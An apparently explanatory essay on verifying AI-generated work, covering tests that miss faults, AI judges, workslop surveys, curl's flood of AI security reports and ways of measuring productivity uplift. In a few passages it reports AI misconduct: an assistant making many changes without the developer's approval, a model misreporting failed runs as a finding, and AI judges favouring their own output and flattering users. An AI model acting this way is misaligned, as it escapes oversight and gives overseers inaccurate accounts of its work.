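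The person checking the work need not be the most senior programmer. In Anthropic's data, people in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in 26%, a much smaller gap than the one between novices at a task and everyone else. The sales manager may judge discount rules better than an engineer with 20 years' experience. Enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to choosing a checker. Among the students in Texas, a preference for learning with AI correlated only weakly with skill at using it (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

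Finally, the analyst needs a rule for when to ask for help. She might pass the dashboard to the engineer if she can't explain a figure after 20 minutes, with a note of what she has already checked. Among Claude Code sessions that hit trouble, novices reached verified success in only 4%, versus 15% for experts, so letting her keep trying with the agent is unlikely to save the engineer's time. If the engineer already checks quickly and well without AI, the results from Alibaba are a reason to let the engineer keep working that way.

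### Training people to reject bad output

If experienced people do all the difficult checking, nobody else learns to do it. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied what experienced people do differently. They interviewed ten senior and ten junior software engineers, and had the juniors use an AI agent on a debugging task that seniors had suggested, based on a real case in which a program got stuck in an endless loop without showing an error message. Five of the seniors then reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

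On familiar work, juniors and seniors both used small, specific prompts. On unfamiliar work, juniors often left too much to the agent, or tried to correct its mistakes without much sense of what was wrong. Seniors used AI for ideas or minor tasks. They kept control by giving detailed instructions, and drew on instincts they had developed before AI. The expert users in Anthropic's sessions similarly gave precise directions and told Claude what to verify. Feng and colleagues studied too few engineers to show how much each of these habits helps.

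A junior analyst can practise the same habits. Before she opens a dashboard, she can write down roughly what total she expects and which two figures should match. When something looks wrong, she should try to find the cause before asking AI to fix it, and when she does use AI, she should ask it for an explanation. This will take longer at first, so her manager has to allow for the extra time. If the team judges her only by how many dashboards she finishes, she will probably let AI do the checking and learn little.

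Feng and colleagues suggest that teams review prompts together with code. The junior records the main prompts and explains why she used them, and the senior comments on her reasoning as well as the result. The senior can then see whether a mistake came from a vague request, a wrong assumption or a failure to check. Reviewing one dashboard a week, preferably one that went wrong, would give them plenty to discuss without reviewing every prompt.

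Experienced staff can also write down what they look for. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft were already turning unwritten knowledge into instructions and standards for AI. The same notes could help a new colleague, for example by explaining that refunds appear in the accounts a month late. In Texas, beginners who received a map of the topics to study, in a recommended order, averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for those who used ChatGPT without one. The difference was only weakly significant, but the map seemed to help most among those least skilled at using AI. Requiring an extra hour of study a day made no difference.

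The team can test whether the training works by saving real AI mistakes and mixing them with sound work. It might give the analyst ten dashboards with known errors and ten without, then count both the errors she catches and the good dashboards she rejects. Someone who rejects everything will catch every error but also send back ten good dashboards. One round is not enough to trust her with expensive decisions, because a person who normally catches 60% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching at least nine out of ten. Repeating the test every few months would give a better estimate and keep her in practice as real errors become rarer.

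Training takes up the expensive time that the team wanted to save, but it can prevent losses worth more than that time. Suppose an hour of the engineer's coaching each month raises the share of serious errors the analyst catches from 50% to 70%. If the analyst checks ten dashboards a month, one in five has a serious error, and each missed error costs $2,000, the coaching prevents $800 of damage a month and costs $600 of the engineer's time. The gain grows if the analyst becomes faster or eventually takes over some of the checks that only the engineer can do now.

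## Using AI to check and select AI output

The coaching in that example costs $600 a month, which a company might hope to avoid by having AI do the checking. If one agent can build a dashboard cheaply, perhaps another can check it and a third can choose the best of ten versions. Side quests would then matter much less, because they would no longer take up skilled people's attention.

Cheap checking would not be enough by itself. The shared dashboard, which cost $605 and returned $400, would still lose $5 if checking were free. A system that recognised beforehand that the dashboard wasn't worth building would avoid the $605 cost. AI therefore has to judge whether work is worth doing as well as whether it is correct.

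### Correct work that nobody needs

Suppose the sales manager asks an agent for a program that forecasts each region's sales for the coming week, with an average error below 5%. A second agent tests the program on last year's data and finds an average error of 3%, so the program meets its specification. But the manager orders stock once a quarter and can't change an order in between, so even a perfect weekly forecast would not change anything she does.

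Further tests would measure the error more precisely, but they would not reveal this problem, because neither the program nor its specification includes how she orders stock. A good agent might ask her what she would do with the forecast, but thinking about the answer would take some of the attention that AI was supposed to save.

### Why generated tests miss costly faults

Weber's exam-grading application had 415 automated tests after three days and 804 by July 2026. The AI assistant that wrote the code also wrote the tests. In their October 2026 experience report, Weber and colleagues say that writing and rewriting code became easy, but someone still had to check whether each version worked and met the need. Weber also had to diagnose faults and make decisions such as where to store students' data.

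Four features passed every test and then failed when she used them. One was supposed to display a document inside the page, but the browser blocked it for security reasons. Another produced nothing because a length limit had cut off the language model's answer. The tests couldn't catch either fault because they ran without a real browser and replaced the language model with a mock that returned a prepared answer.

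Generated tests cover easy cases best because those are the easiest to write tests for. An assistant can produce dozens of tests for a function that adds up marks, since each needs only some marks and the correct total. Testing how a program works with a browser or another company's service requires setting up the actual browser or service, so there are fewer of these tests, and many use mocks instead. The number of passing tests keeps growing, but the most serious faults are often in the parts with few tests.

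Weber and colleagues cite *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024), in which generated tests detected less than a tenth of the faults in a benchmark. Current models probably do better. Engineers can direct AI towards harder cases by deliberately adding faults to a program and asking for tests that catch them, but someone has to decide to do this.

Sometimes nobody checked the output. On the fifth day, the assistant made a long run of changes without stopping for Weber's approval, and only five of that day's 39 code commits had a specification. Weber then blocked the assistant from changing the main version of the code directly. Of the next 27 code changes, 26 had a test and 22 had a specification.

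The assistant's advice was also unreliable. When Weber suggested gathering the scoring rules in one place, the assistant called this over-engineering, and she accepted that. The same afternoon she added a second way of grading, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results without an error message. These are one developer's observations of her own project, so they can't show how common such failures are.

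Other teams have automated more of the checking. Weber and colleagues describe a study by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) of a company that told its engineers to double their output. Both output and reviewers' workload doubled, and automated review overtook human review. Davis and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who read almost none of the generated code and automated every check he could express as a rule. Users still found a fault that these checks had missed.

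### Better than experts at experiments, below standard at office work

AI has also become good at making some kinds of choices. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for every attempt, so programming skill could not determine the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison.

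Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing the model and the expert each needed to reach the same score. For example, a model is twice as efficient if it takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run including pay. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

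Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a less impressive result when it tried models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models' output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

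| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Eight fixed research problems | Tasks from Epoch's own work |
| Grading | Automatic score | People, using the standard for employees |
| Compared with | Best expert attempt on each problem | Work that Epoch would accept |
| Result | Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing | No model met the standard on any task |

In an earlier round of Epoch's test, a model misinterpreted its own results. The round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one of them, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automated check of the report's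 figures against the experiment's records would have missed this error, because the figures were correct.

Both results can be true because TasteVal leaves out much of what Epoch tested. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and designed them so that solutions were easy to verify. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and a model that saw its score after each experiment could drop a bad idea and try another. It did not have to decide whether the problem was worth solving or which result to share with a colleague.

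Reusing existing ideas also did little harm in TasteVal. Neither the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' solutions contained a component that was new to the literature. The two tests also measure different things, since a model can reach a given score quickly and still write a report that Epoch would send back.

TasteVal shows signs of the weaknesses that Epoch found. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake luck for progress.

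Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scores and the scoring method from the models on four of the problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't see them either. Still, the drops are consistent with the models depending heavily on a clear score.

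Even a clear score may not help if the task needs a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

The sales manager can therefore reasonably let an agent try 50 ways to reduce a forecast's error, as long as it has reliable data to test them on. These results give her much less reason to let the agent decide which forecast the company needs.

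### AI as a judge of drafts and ideas

A company could instead have AI generate ten reports and pick the best, but AI judges tend to prefer their own output, and better models have not fixed this. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. The effect had largely disappeared for 44% of them, including the tendency to invent references, which was mostly gone. But AI judges' preference for their own output was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. Another was the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers, so a manager who says which chart she likes may be told it is the best one.

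Using a different model as the judge avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may still fail to recognize the same errors. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of those errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do. In that case the second checker catches nothing new, though its approval is still reassuring.

AI judges also disagree with specialists about which ideas are promising. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI generated from their own papers. Automated judges, including the most advanced models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Giving the judges extra literature or telling them to act as scientists helped only a little.

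Training on the scientists' ratings helped much more. A fairly small model trained this way did up to 27% better than the most advanced models, and its ratings matched the scientists' about as consistently as human peer reviewers' ratings match each other. A company that records which analyses people used, and why they rejected others, might be able to train a useful filter the same way.

Such a filter would also learn people's biases. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. They also rated the ideas before anyone had tested them. Records of what people did with past dashboards would be better training data than opinions about new ones, but the records take longer to collect.

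### What METR's researchers expected from stronger agents

Even with much stronger agents, people might still be short of time for choosing and understanding. In an exercise that METR published in March 2026, Kwa had three colleagues play themselves for two simulated days with imaginary agents. These agents had a 50% success rate on well-defined tasks that would take a person about 200 hours, about 17 times as long as the tasks real agents could manage that February. The players recorded in a spreadsheet what they and their agents would do each hour, and Kwa refereed.

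Most players estimated that they would get three to five times as much done as with the agents of the time. The agents carried out ideas almost as fast as the players could describe them, so the players spent their time setting priorities, keeping track of projects and understanding results. By the second day, one player was fully occupied with understanding what his two colleagues' agents had built. Kwa also sketched a future research project that would last about 42 days but need only about eight hours of agents' work. Experiments, outside contractors and reviews would take up most of the remaining time.

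This result comes partly from the rules, which made the agents extremely good at easily verified work and only decent at the rest, and left the referee to decide how well the rest went. The exercise shows where three experienced researchers expect to run short of time, but real agents could perform differently.

Kwa suggests that agents should supply "proofs of correctness" with their work. These could include tests, instructions for reproducing a result, and a list showing which code implements each line of the design. In extreme cases, an agent could provide a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A reviewer could check this evidence much faster than the code. The evidence would still show only that the work meets its specification, so an agent could prove that the weekly forecast works without noticing that the manager orders quarterly.

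Tom Cunningham, one of the players, proposed that agents also predict what particular reviewers will say and explain each prediction. An author could then address the obvious objections and ask for a real review only when it is likely to add something new. This might help prevent side quests. For example, if an agent correctly predicts that the manager will say "I only order once a quarter", nobody has to build the weekly forecast.

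It is unclear how accurate such predictions would be. The closest measurement comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. That is accurate enough to help decide which experiments to run first, but not to replace running them. A colleague's objections may be harder to predict than a score, especially if they depend on something she has never written down.

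Cunningham compares his role in the game to a professor's role in running a laboratory. He thinks many professors lack the time to understand detailed arguments, so their students have little reason to check them, and the papers become superficial. He worries less about this with agents, because verification takes little effort. That is a good reason to be optimistic about calculations, but Epoch's results suggest that it applies less well to conclusions.

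### Dividing the work and measuring what AI misses

The sales manager should decide for herself whether a piece of work is worth starting. An agent can help by predicting colleagues' objections, looking for an existing dashboard that answers the question, and listing reasons not to build a new one. It is safer for her to ask for those reasons before saying she likes the idea.

The team can then automate every check that has a known right answer. An agent can compare totals with the accounts, look for duplicate customers, open every link and rerun the analysis from the original data. A different model should write these checks, and a third agent can insert faults to see whether the checks catch them. Weber found that blocking the agent from publishing until the checks have passed is safer than relying on it to stop.

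Someone should check by hand any work that could lead to an expensive mistake, and open it in the program its users will have. Checking a random sample of the rest is enough. The sample has to include work the AI checker approved, because examining only what it flagged will reveal its false alarms but none of its misses.

Suppose an AI checker examines 240 charts in a quarter and flags 40. A person checks all 40 and finds serious errors in 30. She then checks a random 50 of the 200 approved charts and finds serious errors in two. That is 4% of the sample, so the checker probably missed about eight such charts among the 200 and caught 30 out of 38, or 79%. At half an hour per chart, checking 90 charts instead of 240 saves her 75 hours.

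A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. The true number of misses could easily be between two and about 25, so the checker may have caught anywhere from 55% to 94% of the errors. Combining several quarters would narrow that range. The team can also test the checker on the same saved work as the junior analyst, which costs very little even for hundreds of charts. But old errors may be easier to find than new ones, so these trials can't replace the random sample.

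The estimate also shows when to check more by hand. Half an hour of checking costs $50 at $100 an hour, and each approved chart has about a 4% chance of containing a serious error. Assuming the checker would find the error, checking another chart is worthwhile when a missed error would do more than $1,250 of damage. If only the data engineer can do the check, at $600 an hour, the threshold rises to $7,500.

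Measuring bad choices is harder, because nobody sees how useful a rejected idea would have been. Suppose an agent ranks 60 proposed charts and recommends ten. The team could build those ten plus three picked at random from the other 50, at an extra cost of $465 ($155 each), without telling users which are which. If users act on the rejected charts as often as on the recommended ones over several quarters, the ranking is not helping.

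The team should repeat both measurements whenever it changes the model or gives the checker a new kind of work. A newer model may catch more wrong totals but be just as biased toward its own charts.

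## Limiting the work passed on to colleagues

Someone who has AI write a report saves time, but their colleagues then spend time checking it. An AI checker can catch some bad charts before anyone opens them, though people still have to read the rest.

Suppose an analyst spends 10 minutes having AI write a ten-page report on customer complaints, and five colleagues then spend 20 minutes each working out what matters in it and whether it is right, for a total of 110 minutes. By hand, he would have spent an hour writing a one-page summary that each colleague could read in five minutes, for a total of 85 minutes. AI saved 50 minutes of his own time, but the team as a whole spent 25 minutes more.

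If he had spent another 15 minutes cutting the AI report to one page, he would have saved his colleagues 75 minutes and reduced the total to 50 minutes, but his own figures would include only the 15 minutes he lost. If the report is a side quest that he would never have written by hand, all 110 minutes are extra work, though he may still count 50 minutes as saved.

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft staff what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them (*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*). Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 18.9% complained that senders saved time by leaving work to the reader. One respondent had written a document and received an AI summary of it from a colleague, who asked whether the summary was correct. The 18.9% figure counts people who raised the problem unprompted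 and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### How much time workslop takes

The best-known estimate comes from researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, they surveyed 1,150 US desk workers in August and September 2025. The researchers described workslop without using the word, and 40% of respondents said they had received some in the past month. Those respondents reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. Using respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month.

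BetterUp calls this a cost per employee, but it applies only to employees who receive workslop. The researchers also estimated that a company with 10,000 staff would lose more than $9 million a year. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* explains that this estimate accounts for the share of staff affected, about 41%. Averaged over all staff, the cost is about $76 per person a month.

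Even that figure may be too high. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* says dealing with each instance took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work properly. Most of the two hours is therefore work shifted from one employee to another, and the company's net loss would be nearer $1.6 million than $9 million. But this assumes somebody needed the work. If the document was a side quest, nobody would otherwise have spent the time, and the whole two hours are a loss unless the result is useful.

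The survey also relies on people's memories of annoying incidents and their guesses about whether a colleague had used AI. Offices produced empty memos long before AI, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. The results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Axios reports that 18% of AI users admitted sending content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality", while BetterUp reports that 53% of respondents said at least some of the work they sent might be workslop. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 in one place and 1,150 in another, and ends its account by advertising its coaching platform as a remedy.

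Later estimates are similar, but not clearly independent. The preprint *Workslop* reports that 38% of 962 full-time American desk workers in a representative survey had received workslop, and that dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month. That averages about 1.3 hours across everyone surveyed, or less than 1% of a full-time month. It also reports that 52.7% had sent some, close enough to BetterUp's 53% that the two may share data. By March 2026, BetterUp and Stanford had extended their research to nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that 44% of the Canadian desk workers had received some in the past month.

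In Lockey and Gillespie's global survey, reported in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025), 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes people who had done so only once. *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum* (Schawbel, 2026) cites a survey of 2,500 employees and IT managers, run by Schawbel's own firm and the software company GoTo, in which 77% said that AI-generated work takes longer to review than human work. There is good evidence that many people receive such work, but nobody in these surveys timed how long it took to deal with.

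### Extra tasks that colleagues have to finish

Some of the work passed on to colleagues starts when people use AI to do work that is normally a colleague's job. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye found this at a 200-person technology company, in research published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. They were on site two days a week from April to December 2025, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* They also followed internal communication channels and held about 40 in-depth interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and operations.

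At one company, which had not required anyone to use AI, product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows*, people without programming experience then informally asked engineers to help finish their half-complete pull requests. Such help is easy to overlook because the designer appears to have produced some code and the engineer appears to have done nothing.

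Some of the employees who sent prompts during breaks also struggled to relax away from work, because they could always send another. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many hours AI added. Ranganathan and Ye suggest taking deliberate pauses, working on fewer tasks at once, and batching AI notifications. These proposals are sensible but still need testing.

### An open inbox at curl

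A company can tell its staff what to send, but an open-source project usually accepts reports from anyone. The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations, so its maintainers take reports of security flaws seriously. In September 2025 they were receiving three or four a week. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that a team of seven assessed them and that each report took anywhere from hours to several days.

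At that time curl paid a bounty of $500 to $10,000 for a real vulnerability, and AI made it easy to try for the money. One report from May 2025 included detailed but fake output from a debugging tool, and the function it listed as faulty did not exist. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Stenberg's estimate that the share of reports with a real vulnerability had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

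Stenberg first tried milder measures. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, and curl ended the bounty on 1 February.

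Reports have since become much better. By April, made-up reports had almost disappeared, and 15–16% of reports contained a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. The main reason is more likely to be better AI tools than the end of the bounty, because early figures showed little change and the improvement began in March. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Some people who wanted only the bounty money may also have stopped submitting reports.

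The number of reports also doubled. If a team receives 3.5 reports a week and 5% are real, it gets roughly one real vulnerability every six weeks. With seven reports a week and 15% real, it gets about one a week. The team now checks about seven reports for each vulnerability instead of 20 or more, but it has twice as many reports to check and six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

In May, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Better reports also take longer to assess, according to his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The team can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but it has to understand a real bug before deciding whether an attacker could use it.

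By late October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day for days at a time. On 5 November, a single email brought 45 more from a free Anthropic service that curl had asked to scan its code (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of the claimed vulnerabilities as low severity and one as medium. Even at three hours each, checking them would take one person more than three weeks. The team can't accept such claims unchecked. When someone used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl in May, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one, according to a post in Stenberg's *Tag Archives*.

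In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that AI reports about curl are now typically accurate, and that following advice to ignore them would leave users vulnerable. Scanning curl may be a side quest for the person who does it, but fixing a real flaw can easily be worth a few days' work. The benefit is spread over billions of devices, while a handful of maintainers do the work. Stenberg would like companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

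### When checking no longer pays

The maintainers have kept checking, but other people may give up. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models what happens then. In the model, some producers rely on years of learning and others rely mainly on AI, and a reader can't tell their work apart at a glance. Checking is worthwhile when

g × Δq ≥ c,

where c is the cost of checking one item and Δq is how much more the careful work is worth. The remaining term, g, measures how reliably a check separates the two kinds of work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

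Suppose a careful analysis is worth $400, a careless one is worth $100, and checking takes an hour, which costs $100. If g is 0.5, checking gains $150 and is worth the time. If AI makes careless work look so good that g falls to 0.25, checking gains only $75, so a sensible reader stops checking.

Without checks, everyone receives the same reward, which depends on the average quality. If half of the analyses are careful, the reward is $250. Someone who spends $300 worth of time on a careful analysis loses $50, while someone who spends $10 on a careless one gains $240. When the first person stops doing careful analyses, the reward falls. Once only 30% of the analyses are careful, it is $190, and people whose careful work costs $200 stop too. In an office the reward may be credit or promotion instead of money, but the incentive is the same.

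In Cao's examples, people keep checking AI output where mistakes have serious consequences. Doctors still review hospital summaries written by AI, and lawyers check their citations because courts punish them for invented ones. By contrast, at least 50 of 300 submissions examined from ICLR 2026, an AI conference, contained fabricated citations that their three to five reviewers had missed. Less evidence supports the last step of the model, in which careful producers leave because nobody rewards them. Cao points to falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but the decline could have other causes.

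Cao also uses curl's 2025 figures as an example of volume overwhelming checkers. Since then, the share of valid reports has roughly tripled, and the team is still checking them. In the model's terms, missing a vulnerability has serious consequences, and AI has made some checks more reliable because many reports now include a program that reproduces the fault. If the fault appears, the reporter's experience in security doesn't matter. The model fits better where there is no such test, as with a memo about next year's strategy.

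Unlike buyers in an anonymous market, colleagues also know who sent them a report. About half of the people in BetterUp's survey thought workslop senders were less creative, capable and reliable, so careless senders already lose some of their reputation. But readers often judge by style. In the Microsoft survey, 76 people treated stock phrases or formatting as signs that nobody had reviewed the work. Careful colleagues may be judged unfairly because they write like a chatbot, and careless senders can learn to remove the signs.

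### Rules for senders, and the good work they turn away

Any rule that makes it harder to send bad work also makes it harder to send good work. The most useful evidence comes from the curl project, but it introduced its rules without a comparison group, so their effects are hard to isolate.

| Rule | Experience so far | Good work it may turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on open work | In use at curl since October 2026 | Delays people with many good changes |
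| Smaller submissions | curl asks for brief explanations | Large changes that are hard to split |
| Sender explains and vouches for the work | Many Microsoft staff expect it; untested as a rule | Correct work by beginners |
| Stated purpose | Untested | Exploration whose use is not yet clear |
| No payment | curl ended its bounty; reports kept increasing | Reports by people who need the money |
| Refundable deposit | Only a proposal | Uncertain reports that deserve a look |
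| Bans and public criticism | Of little help at curl | Later work by people who made an honest mistake |

A limit on open work gives people a reason to send their best work first. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Daniel's week* that each curl contributor may now have only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a week, and five people each have two useful changes and two side quests to send her. A limit of two per person lets all ten useful changes through if everyone sends those first. If people choose at random, the limit shortens her queue but doesn't improve what she reviews.

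A limit on the number of changes also tempts people to combine several into one, so it should come with a limit on size. With only a size limit, someone can split one long report into ten short ones. Companies have some reason to try both, since agents tend to produce larger changes and reviewers already spend longer on them. In the analyst's case, a one-page limit would have saved his colleagues more time than any limit on the number of reports.

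Requiring the sender to vouch for the work matches what many people already expect. In the Microsoft survey, 63.6% said that senders should read and verify AI output before sharing it, and 21.8% said they should understand it well enough to explain and answer for it. Senders who just add "please verify" hand the checking to the reader. Asking senders what they have checked is more useful than requiring them to disclose their use of AI. A disclosure rule failed at curl, and Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which disclosure made readers trust the sender less, so such a rule can punish honest people.

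Choudhuri and colleagues propose including a short summary with each piece of work, covering who is accountable, what AI contributed, what people checked, what remains uncertain and what the reader should do. AI could draft it, as long as the sender confirms and completes it. They have not tested the idea, and a summary that nobody reads carefully would be one more document. When Stenberg put questions to people who had sent AI reports, he often received AI answers. A manager can instead ask an analyst face to face where a figure came from, because a conversation is harder to fake.

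This rule could turn away correct work by beginners, who may not yet be able to explain it. A team can make an exception when the work comes with strong evidence, such as a program that reproduces a fault. Otherwise, the beginner can ask for help and say which part she doesn't understand. That still takes a colleague's time, but he knows what he is being asked to do and can decline.

The analyst can state a report's purpose in one sentence, for example "Please decide by Friday whether to change the refund policy." If he can't, his colleagues probably don't need the report. Requiring a purpose could discourage exploration, so the team might allow rough work labeled "prototype, no need to read". A few people in the Microsoft survey said they were happy to receive rough AI output if the sender made its status and purpose clear.

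Deposits are harder to get right. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each security report and paying back $20 if the report proved real. Anyone less than 50% sure that a report was real would then expect to lose money by submitting it. This would discourage reports with a 40% chance of being real, even though curl's average is only about 15%. For a reporter with a 15% chance of being right to break even, curl would have to pay back about $67, which would bring back much of the old bounty.

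A project can also share the work of checking reports instead of turning them away. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. This approach loses no good reports, but attackers can read about minor flaws before the team has fixed them. It also works only if capable people volunteer. A week after the change, Stenberg (2026) explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* how readers could help.

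A company that requires every report to have a stated purpose can check whether the rule excludes useful work. Suppose the sales manager sends back 40 reports in a quarter for not stating one. She could read ten of them, chosen at random. If one would have changed a decision, the rule is probably saving more time than it wastes, but if four would have, it is too strict.

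## Measuring the value added instead of the time saved

The sales manager can check whether a rule turns away useful reports by reading a few that it rejected. She will find it harder to tell whether a quarter's AI-assisted charts, code and reports were worth the effort, because most of her company's figures measure how much people produced or how long the work would have taken before AI.

### Why activity counts mislead

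Companies like to count lines of code, commits, reports and tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill usage) because software can do it automatically. Before AI, counts of code, commits and reports were a crude indication of value, since someone who spent a week writing 500 lines usually had a good reason. An agent can write 500 lines in minutes, so the same count is now much weaker evidence that anyone needed them.

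According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, developers made about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. The world's software was almost certainly not improving 14 times as fast. Token counts are an even worse measure of value, because tokens are an expense. An agent that keeps retrying a failed repair uses more of them than one that finds the fault at once.

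Agents also tend to write longer code for the same job. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their counts of lines and files, but not of commits, pull requests and releases. They also found that developers were not splitting their work into smaller commits. Counting commits instead of lines therefore removes some of the padding, but not the side quests, which also produce commits.

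A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar point about the share of code that AI writes. The post's author guesses that when AI writes 90% of a company's code, its engineers are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate "lots of very low value code". The 90% figure alone might suggest a tenfold gain.

Counts become even less reliable when managers turn them into targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a manager starts rewarding analysts for the number of reports they write, an analyst who used to answer ten questions in ten reports can have an agent spread the same answers over thirty. Padding the count by hand would have been tedious, which limited it, but now it takes a few prompts. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to inflate the count. It still considers the eightfold rise in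 code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

### Three measures of uplift

Time saved depends on which tasks people have in mind, even if it looks like a better measure than output. Cunningham and Whitfill therefore distinguish three kinds of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity. Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer a typical day's work from before AI would take without AI than with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people do now that they have AI. Uplift in value is the ratio of what a day's work is worth with AI to what it was worth before.

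METR illustrates them with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Writing a document or a pull request takes her an hour, and she does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old day's work, four of each, took eight hours without AI and would now take six, so the uplift on old tasks is 33% (8/6 ≈ 1.33). Her new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 50%.

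To calculate the uplift in value, METR supposes that a day's work is worth the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests. This formula weights the two equally and rewards having both, since pull requests are worth nothing without a document. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an increase of 41%.

In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer still splits her eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, so she goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. Her original output would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, and her new output would take 24 hours without AI. The value of her output rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4.

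| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, the engineer could truthfully tell her manager that AI had made her 67% or 200% more productive, depending on which day's work she meant.

### Why value lies in between

The three measures fall in this order because the engineer is free to choose her tasks. In the example where AI doubles her speed on pull requests, she could keep her old mix of work and do a third more of it in eight hours, which would raise its value by a third. She chooses a different mix, which must be worth at least as much to her, so the value of her work rises by at least 33%.

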